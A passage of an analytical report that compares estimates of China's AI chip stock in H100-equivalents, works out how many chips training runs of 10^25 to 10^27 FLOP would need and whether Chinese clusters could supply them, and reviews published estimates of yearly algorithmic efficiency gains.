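| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,200,000 |

The conversion assumes 16-bit numbers throughout, although the March announcement does not state a precision.

The increase of about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 is plausible. Huawei and the next four Chinese makers shipped roughly 400,000 H100e in those months, Nvidia's legal sales added at least some, and smugglers probably brought in more.

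The growth in the previous six months is harder to explain. The official figure doubled, adding about 810,000 H100e, which is about as much as Huawei's output for the whole of 2025 and ChinaTalk's estimate of that year's smuggling combined. Data centres may have switched on a backlog of chips bought earlier, or officials may have started to count facilities they had previously left out, in which case part of the growth comes from better counting.

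Official sources also give different figures. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, as putting capacity at 2.4 million petaFLOP/s at the end of June 2026. That is 10% above the other figure for the same date, a difference of about 217,000 H100e. Both are consistent with 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, so they differ only on how much capacity grew in the following six months.

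It is unclear how officials collect the data. In December 2025 the head of the National Data Administration said that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOP/s of computing power and assign work to 96,000 petaFLOP/s (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). If those figures use the same numerical precision as the national total, the platform could monitor just over half of that total. The rest must come from surveys, company reports or estimates, which may or may not include smuggled chips.

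The total can depend heavily on the counting method. For 2023, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives 230 exaFLOP/s by counting data centres and 435 exaFLOP/s by adding up six years of server shipments. Its statement that China had 31% of the world's computing power is based on the larger figure. Both counts include ordinary servers as well as AI hardware, so the 31% is not a share of AI chips.

The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告* (2025) puts China's computing power in 2024 at 280 exaFLOP/s, but that total is for 32-bit numbers and covers all kinds of computing. It isn't directly comparable with the 1,590 for 2025, because much of the nearly sixfold increase comes from the change in units.

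The official figure is still the better of the two checks so far, because converting it does not require a guess like Corvino's 20%. It falls well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.1 million to 3 million H100e for chips inside China. If the true number were near the top of that range, the official count would be missing almost half of the chips. That is possible because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain, but the official figure does not support it. The figure also cannot be used to check the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk places abroad.

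### Customs records

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a data explorer that combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced it in October 2026. Epoch AI's figure of about 10% for China's share since 2022, which includes Chinese-made chips, comes from this explorer.

The explorer counts chips by location, so China's share leaves out rented offshore chips. Whether smuggled chips are counted depends on which country's records are used. Chinese import records can reveal shipments that are missing from the exporter's statistics, as Juniewicz found for Malaysia, but a server that a smuggler declares as something else will go undetected in both.

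Converting the 10% into a number of chips requires a world total for the same period. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e. A tenth of that is 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million inside China. But world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the 20 million is for the end of 2025, that growth rate would put the total at nearly 50 million by the end of September 2026, and a tenth of it at nearly 5 million. China could not have obtained that many chips from the known sources of supply by then. The customs share therefore supports ChinaTalk's count only if the share is for a period that ended around the end of 2025.

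### Why the published shares differ

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%. Six months later, the customs explorer put it at about 10%, and ChinaTalk had already given about an eighth. Adding China's chips in stages and comparing them with the same world total of 20 million H100e removes most of the difference between these estimates.

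Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8%. The owners explorer covers roughly the same chips, since it includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland customers. Adding the other Chinese makers brings the share to 6.8%. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips raises it to 9%, while using Epoch AI's higher estimate of 660,000 H100e instead would raise it to 10%. Including offshore chips raises ChinaTalk's total from 9% to 14%, or about a seventh.

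| Estimate | Date | Definition of China's chips | Coverage | Approximate H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Owned by Chinese companies | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei; no smuggled or rented chips | 1.0–1.2 million | Just over 5% |
| Official figure | End of 2025 | Installed in China | AI computing at 16 bits; smuggled chips unclear | 1.6 million | 8% |
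| ChinaTalk, without offshore | About the end of 2025 | Located in China | Legal, smuggled and domestic chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Epoch AI, customs | Since 2022; published October 2026 | Located in China | Imports in customs data and domestic chips | 2 million, if the period ends in 2025 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk, total | About the end of 2025 | Available to Chinese companies | All four channels | 2.8 million | 14% |
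| ChinaTalk, from demand | About the end of 2025 | Needed for Chinese workloads | Includes work done on rented chips | 2.8 million, or 1.4 million if idle chips count once | 7–14% |

The shares for the official figure and for ChinaTalk's estimates use the 20 million total, so they depend on when that total was measured. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million in January. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be 19% of the world's computing power using the January total, rather than 14% using 20 million, with no change in China's chip stock.

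The estimates of chips inside China at the end of 2025 roughly agree, ranging from 1.6 million to 2 million H100e. They are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI. The larger dispute is over whether to include rented chips, and no customs record or Chinese statistic can show how many there are.

### Judging a new figure

The first thing to check is the date of each figure. China's official total rose 177% in the year to June 2026, so at that pace a figure three months old is more than a fifth too low. China's share of the world total is even less reliable when the two totals come from different dates, because the world total may grow by a third in a single quarter.

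Converting a figure in exaFLOP/s to H100 equivalents means dividing it by the H100's rating at the same precision, so the figure's precision must be stated. Converting a chip count requires knowing the mix of models, which IDC's count of Nvidia's sales in China does not include.

The list of channels matters most. Moving from the narrowest definition in the table to the widest more than doubles China's share.

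Retired chips matter less for now because most of the computing power arrived recently. ChinaTalk counts chips acquired and does not subtract those that have burnt out, so its total is somewhat larger than the number still working. If every A100, A800 and MI250X had already failed, the total would fall by only about 100,000 H100e, or less than 4%. The correction will grow as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age, especially for smuggled chips that Nvidia will not repair.

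Finally, the computing power that Chinese companies use can shrink while the stock of chips they own grows. This could happen in 2027 if the American licence rule of November 2026 cuts off rented clusters.

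## From chips on paper to usable training compute

A total in H100-equivalents adds up the chips' peak speeds. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China describes what those chips could do if they all ran constantly at full speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Usable compute, the amount they can deliver for a particular job, is much lower because chips spend time waiting for data, machines break down, and any one developer controls only some of the hardware. Training a large model and answering its users' questions also put different demands on a chip, so a stock that is large enough for one can be too small for the other.

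### How many chips a training run needs

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. DeepSeek achieved about 35% of that speed when it trained V3 on H800s, which makes 35% a reasonable assumption for Nvidia's chips. There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time one H100 delivers:

989 × 10^12 × 35% × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Two round amounts of training compute that governments have used as thresholds then require:

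10^26 ÷ (2.7 × 10^21) ≈ 37,000 H100s

10^25 ÷ (2.7 × 10^21) ≈ 3,700 H100s

The 90-day run length is a convention, and half as many chips would take twice as long. Even at the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 1.15 million H100e inside China, the larger run would use about 3% of the stock and the smaller one about 0.3%. But the calculation assumes that a developer has 37,000 chips as good as an H100 in one cluster and keeps them running for three months.

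### Where the other 65% goes

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units never paused. In a real training run they pause constantly, while they wait for data from the chip's own memory or from other chips, and while the chip does work other than multiplying matrices. Utilisation measured on a real run already includes these delays, so an analyst who starts from DeepSeek's 35% utilisation and then takes off another 20% for the H800's slow links counts that loss twice.

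Links between chips matter so much in training because thousands of chips must combine their results at every step before any of them can start the next, so the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole process. DeepSeek hid most of this delay, but doing so took up 15% of each chip's processing units. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company behind LongCat 2.0, grouped its machines into pods of up to 48, with fast links inside each pod. Cunningham reports that the company credits this layout with roughly 30% more training throughput.

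Memory capacity can be a bottleneck too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the chips must store each parameter's recent adjustments as well as its value. LongCat, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 26 terabytes. That would fill 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the training text. Meituan said that memory was its main bottleneck and that its chips had less than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers from this that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Meituan's engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways. A shortage of memory also increases the load on the links between chips, because dividing a model more finely saves memory but makes the chips exchange more data.

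Software affects all these losses, and its share is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years. SemiAnalysis' earlier report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

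Immature software is a problem outside China too. In *InferenceX v2*, SemiAnalysis tested how fast various chips run trained models. AMD's chips were competitive with Nvidia's when the testers used only some of the usual optimisations, but fell well behind when they combined all three of the main ones.

### Time lost to faults

Large clusters break down often because they contain so many parts. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. The other chips need the failed chip's results to continue, so one bad machine can stop the whole run. Developers limit the damage by periodically saving a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. After a fault, they replace the machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

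For Huawei's Ascend chips, Cunningham assumes that between 40% and 75% of elapsed time goes into useful training. The evidence for this range is thin. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation 1.5 times, but gives no baseline for either figure. Meituan says it trained LongCat without having to return to an earlier version of the model. It has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time its engineers spent on recovery.

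Cunningham's reconstruction of the LongCat run gives a rough idea of the combined losses. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. He estimates that this took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would then have averaged about 69 trillion operations per second, including stoppages, which is 21% of the 320 trillion usually quoted for the 910B.

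The figure of 37,000 H100s doesn't separately account for stoppages. If the cluster ran 90% of the time, it would rise to about 41,000.

Faults do less harm when a company is serving users, because it runs many independent copies of a model and the others keep running when one fails. Losses come more from uneven demand. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips running DeepSeek's V4 Pro could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day, but that 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, or 45% to 70% of that figure, is more realistic.

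### The H800 and the H20

An H800 counts as one H100 in H100e, which is nearly right for training if the developer can match DeepSeek's engineering. A less skilled team would lose more performance to the H800's slow links between chips.

The H20's slow arithmetic makes it worth only about 15% of an H100 in training. But memory speed often limits a chip that is answering users, and Nvidia rates the H20's memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the chip is handling only a few answers at once, it finishes the arithmetic quickly and waits for more parameters. The H20's faster memory therefore gives it a 20% lead over the H100 in this kind of work. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e, but here they are worth nearly 1.8 million H100s.

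The advantage shrinks as the chip handles more users at once, because each parameter it fetches then serves several answers. With 8-bit numbers, a parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token. The H20's arithmetic units therefore have as much as they can handle at:

296 trillion ÷ (2 × 4 trillion) = 37 answers at once

The H100 does not reach that point until about 295. For a simple model that uses all its parameters, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous answers. A mixture-of-experts model raises that number because each expert handles only some of the tokens.

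Reading a user's prompt is also heavy on arithmetic, because the chip can process all the words together. SemiAnalysis lists "disaggregated serving" among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to their shortage of chips. It means reading prompts on one group of chips and writing answers on another. This would let a company use H20s only for writing answers, which they do well.

### What an Ascend 910C is worth

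Analysts rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 or 0.77 H100-equivalents (H100e). In an inference test, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, roughly a fifth below that rating.

The loss in training is probably larger. The 910C's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 750 trillion operations per second, so at the 30% utilisation Huawei has reported, it would deliver about 225 trillion. DeepSeek got 343 trillion from each H800, partly because the H800 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers and the 910C cannot. By this measure, a running 910C does 0.66 times as much work as an H800. Cunningham's range of stoppages lowers this to between 0.26 and 0.49, although the lower end probably exaggerates the gap because the H800 figure may leave out some stoppages.

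The gap is wider against Nvidia's newest chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that four of Huawei's Ascend 950s equal one Nvidia GB300. Cunningham finds this reasonable for serving users, where his model gives a ratio of about three to one for the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. For training, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one. At those ratios, Liang's figure of 200,000 Ascend 950s for a training run would rise to 400,000 to 500,000, more than the number of 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

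Huawei's chips can still train strong models, given enough of them. Cunningham's example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that some Western commentators rank with the best. Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train K3, so Cunningham assumes the same amount as for LongCat and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (33 to 146, depending on utilisation and faults). The same number of GB300s would need about five days.

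### A separate unit for serving users

The H100 and the H200 show the limits of a unit based on arithmetic alone. Both have the same processor die, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's five, and its memory is more advanced, so it runs trained models faster.

Epoch AI introduced an alternative in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index ("inference" means running a finished model). The index combines a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory and its communication with other chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

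A measure that gives weight to memory should raise the H20's score relative to the H100's. It probably does not improve China's position overall, because the largest gains come from Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one. In the most favourable setting, SemiAnalysis measured one of these systems, the GB300 NVL72, at 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 setup, with both using 8-bit numbers. In H100e, each of its B300 chips counts as only about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's CloudMatrix system also links many chips closely, in its case 384 Ascends. Cunningham considers that about the right size for serving a model as large as DeepSeek's V4.

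H100e remains the better unit for estimating training, where arithmetic is usually the main constraint. Estimating how many users China's chips can serve requires something like the index, applied to each type of chip separately.

### How many chips stand in one place

A national stock of chips is of little use for a large training run if it is scattered over hundreds of sites. The best-documented large site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI using satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water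 vapour suggested that three of the four were running.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch also scaled down the buildings' capacity because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied (*Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI, 2026). The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

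Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Colossus 2 alone has roughly as much computing power as ChinaTalk's low estimate for the whole of China. Horinger is about the size of the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100e, so on this measure China is two years behind. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The three sites together would hold around 250,000 H100e, less than a seventh of ChinaTalk's central estimate for chips inside the country.

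Horinger is nevertheless large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The run would take between 65 and 122 days if all its 910Cs worked as a single cluster, at 30% utilisation and with Cunningham's range of stoppages. It is uncertain whether they could work as one cluster, because the three working buildings are in two separate zones and the campus probably serves many customers.

China's chips are also divided among companies. In May 2026, Liang reported that DeepSeek had roughly 20,000 H-series equivalents. If each was as good as an H100, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied all of them for more than five months, leaving none for research or customers. China had well over a million H100e at the time, but other companies held almost all of them. The same is true elsewhere to a lesser degree. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing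 power is not held by the top developers.

A developer also can't build a training cluster from whatever chips are available. Cunningham explains that chips from different Chinese makers use different software, number formats and communication systems, and he finds little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. Smaller groups of chips can still run experiments, fine-tune models and serve users, which frees the large uniform clusters for the main training run.

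DeepSeek plans to gather far more chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to about 80,000 H100e. On Cunningham's assumptions for Kimi K3, the cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 64 days (range roughly 43 to 190). But 160,000 chips are half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so few other companies could do the same.

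### What the national total decides

A cluster has to use one type of chip, so comparing a large run with the whole stock makes the run look easier than it is. The table shows how many chips of each type a 90-day run would need, and what share of China's supply of that chip the larger run would use.

| Chip | Assumptions | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Share of China's supply for 10^26 |
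|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 35% utilisation | 3,700 | 37,000 | 32% |
| H20 | 35% utilisation | 25,000 | 250,000 | 17% |
| Ascend 910C | 30% utilisation, working 40–75% of the time | 7,600–14,000 | 76,000–143,000 | 8–16% |
| Ascend 910B | Same rate per chip as Cunningham's estimate for LongCat | 19,000 | 190,000 | 31% |
| Ascend 950DT | Same rate per chip as Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 | 11,000 | 113,000 | 35% of expected 2026 output |

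The shares for the 910C are based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the chips by the end of March 2026. The H20 would probably perform somewhat better than the table suggests, because its memory is more than fast enough for its slow arithmetic.

Any large Chinese technology company could do a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and Meituan appears to have done one using only Chinese chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP is possible, but it would use a substantial part of the supply of one kind of chip and require a site about as large as Horinger. Both conclusions hold whether China has 1.1 million or 3 million H100e.

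The total chip stock matters more for how much else Chinese developers can do. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses up to a fifth of the compute that goes into a model. At that upper end, a model with a final run of 10^26 FLOP needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP in all, or about 46,000 H100s running for a year. If China devoted a fifth of its chips to such projects, and every H100e performed as well as a real H100, ChinaTalk's low estimate would be enough for five projects a year and its high estimate for thirteen. Both numbers would be lower with Huawei's chips, but the gap between them would remain.

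Companies use the same hardware to train models and to run them for customers. Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimates that running finished models uses about seven times as many chips as training does. A company short of chips can delay its next training run or limit customers' usage. A larger national stock eases this tradeoff.

The total begins to matter for much larger runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 370,000 H100s for 90 days. That many chips is 20% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for chips inside China and 32% of its low estimate. No known Chinese site is close to that size. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

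## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

As developers improve their designs and training text, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Over two years, a twofold annual gain is equivalent to having four times as many chips, and a sixtyfold annual gain to having 3,600 times as many. The gap between these estimates is much larger than the roughly threefold gap between low and high counts of chips in China.

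### What the yearly gain measures

If a capability took C0 operations to reach in a base year and C1 operations t years later, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is:

yearly gain = (C0 ÷ C1)^(1/t)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency therefore improved by an average factor of about 1.7 a year (44^(1/7)).

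The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also counts towards the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews the published estimates, mostly uses the term "software progress" instead.

The calculation has to exclude gains that don't change how many FLOP a model needs. Cheaper chips lower the price of a FLOP, and higher utilisation gets more FLOP out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek's DualPipe scheduling raised utilisation for V3, while its mixture of experts reduced the number of operations, so only the mixture of experts counts here. Dario Amodei argued that V3 was on trend by citing a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of training. That cost also reflects any change in the price of a FLOP.

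The price of using a finished model can fall even as training becomes less efficient. Developers often train a small model for much longer than would make the best use of their training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han (2026) say that leading developers overshoot that point by up to 100 times.

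### Fitting a scaling law to old models

The formula also requires a test for whether two models are equally capable. The older test is loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

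Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used loss to compare 230 language models. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on, and added an allowance for its date. The allowance treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and text than it really had, and its size gives the gain in efficiency. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months:

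2^(12 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 2.7

The common estimate is that training becomes about three times more efficient each year, though the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. Compounded from 2012 to 2023, the gain is about 22,000-fold. The data behind this estimate end before developers began to put much of their effort into reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Converting loss into compute magnifies small errors. In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.093. Reducing this remaining loss by a tenth therefore takes about 3.1 times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.154 from a well-known earlier study, the same reduction takes twice as much.

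A more serious objection is that the allowance for date assumes every developer's methods are equally good at any given time, which is plainly untrue. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI describes a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, which would mean 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

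### Linking benchmarks together

Users care about what a model can do, and two models with equal loss can have very different abilities. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure ability more directly, but each is useful for comparing models only over a short period. A test hard enough to separate this year's models would have given nearly every 2020 model a score close to zero.

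Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They took 1,324 scores achieved by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy benchmark, is set to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and the same slope, they would score 29% and 54%. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

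On a common scale of capability, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to compare how much compute models of different years needed to reach the same capability. They estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year.

The equation gives each model a single number, but real models are better at some tasks than others. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which suggests that their developer had concentrated on code. Developers can also train specifically for popular tests, and any gain that doesn't carry over to ordinary work makes progress look faster than it is. In its essay, Epoch AI treats this as a reason to be slightly sceptical of the estimates, but not to discard them.

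The threefold and sixfold estimates differ partly because benchmark scores reflect gains from post-training and from data chosen to help with particular tasks, which may barely affect loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year and progress in loss alone at somewhat under threefold.

### Catching up is faster than leading

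In a 2025 analysis, Aaron Scher argued that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall nearly 60-fold a year, the highest widely cited rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses this rate as the top of a range that starts at threefold.

Unlike Scher, a leading developer wants to know how much compute its new methods saved in building a model better than any before it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably work this out. Suppose the company's 2026 model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the scaling curve for its 2025 methods implies that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The efficiency gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

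A follower tries to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It knows that the goal is reachable, often knows roughly how to reach it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability and took 3% of the compute, a 33-fold gain in efficiency if the compute that went into BERT is left out.

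Distillation cannot fully explain the high rates. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found extremely fast progress. Some of those results are statistical noise. A common method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, so the line can have almost any slope, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold gain per year.

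A single well-matched pair of models gives a more believable number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the difference to estimate a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The overall guess in its essay, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author says this guess might change from one day to the next.

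### How much comes from better data

A tenfold gain in training efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3 would be about a million times more efficient. The Epoch AI essay notes that the two designs don't look a million times different, although V3 has a mixture of experts and several other refinements.

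Patel and Han tested how much of the difference could come from the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the period and newer recipes for 3.7-fold. The two hardly affected each other, so it is reasonable to multiply them:

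12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

44^(1/6) ≈ 1.9 a year

In 2019 the training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 public training datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to select pages that seemed likely to improve a model.

These models were tiny, and Patel and Han warn that the split may not hold for large ones. Data quality matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can tolerate more mediocre text, and filtering too strictly would leave it too little training data. They also think that measuring compute savings understates the value of work on model design, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. They did not test synthetic data, text written by other models, which developers now use widely.

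### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and swapped its modern components one at a time for older ones. Most swaps changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test, including mixtures of experts and better training text, raised the total to 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

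Experiments that varied the amount of compute revealed much of the efficiency gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so it was far larger at the compute levels of 2023 than in a small experiment.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers split compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law implying that developers with more compute should spend most of it on extra parameters. In 2022 the study that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. The two rules imply similar splits for small models but increasingly different ones for larger models, so the correction helped bigger developers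 more.

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the estimated efficiency gains are 352-fold from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from all the improvements that do not depend on scale. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains account for 88% of the total.

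*Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total to the transformer. It noted that this share might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute, which is close to what the later experiments found.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large transformers, so better settings might still narrow the gap.

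If the result holds, the measured rate of progress depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but inventing nothing new. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Because the compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year, some of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress may have been old inventions becoming more effective at larger scales.

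Davidson thinks this inflates companies' own figures much less, because a company compares this year's methods with last year's, not with an LSTM. In his example, training with the new methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP gives a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.3. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily.

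### What it means for a developer with few chips

Another of Davidson's invented examples shows the effect on a smaller company. A mixture of experts is worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit rises steadily in between, it is worth about 3.1 at 10^24. Take one developer that can afford the run of 10^25 and a rival with a tenth of the chips:

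10^25 × 4 = 4 × 10^25

10^24 × 3.1 = 3.1 × 10^24

The rival's chips now do three times as much as before, but the gap in effective compute between the two has widened from 10-fold to about 13-fold.

A company short of chips also has more trouble finding such methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design that helps at large scale may look useless, or even harmful, in a small test, so the developer has to use a lot of compute to learn whether it was worth trying. They conclude that limits on compute, including government limits, could slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues, conversely, that restricting research while compute keeps growing would probably not work.

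Chinese companies are not small by this standard. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 reference run in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so it already gets most of the transformer's efficiency gains. It is at a disadvantage only relative to American companies that can train with more compute. The other sources of efficiency favour DeepSeek. A follower can use distillation with a modest cluster, and if Patel and Han are right, careful text selection helps smaller models most.

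The estimates therefore answer different questions:

| Source | Evidence | What it tracks | Yearly gain | Time for the required compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs with recipes and text of 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, public methods | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | Loss, measured against an LSTM | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
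| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 230 published models | Loss | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
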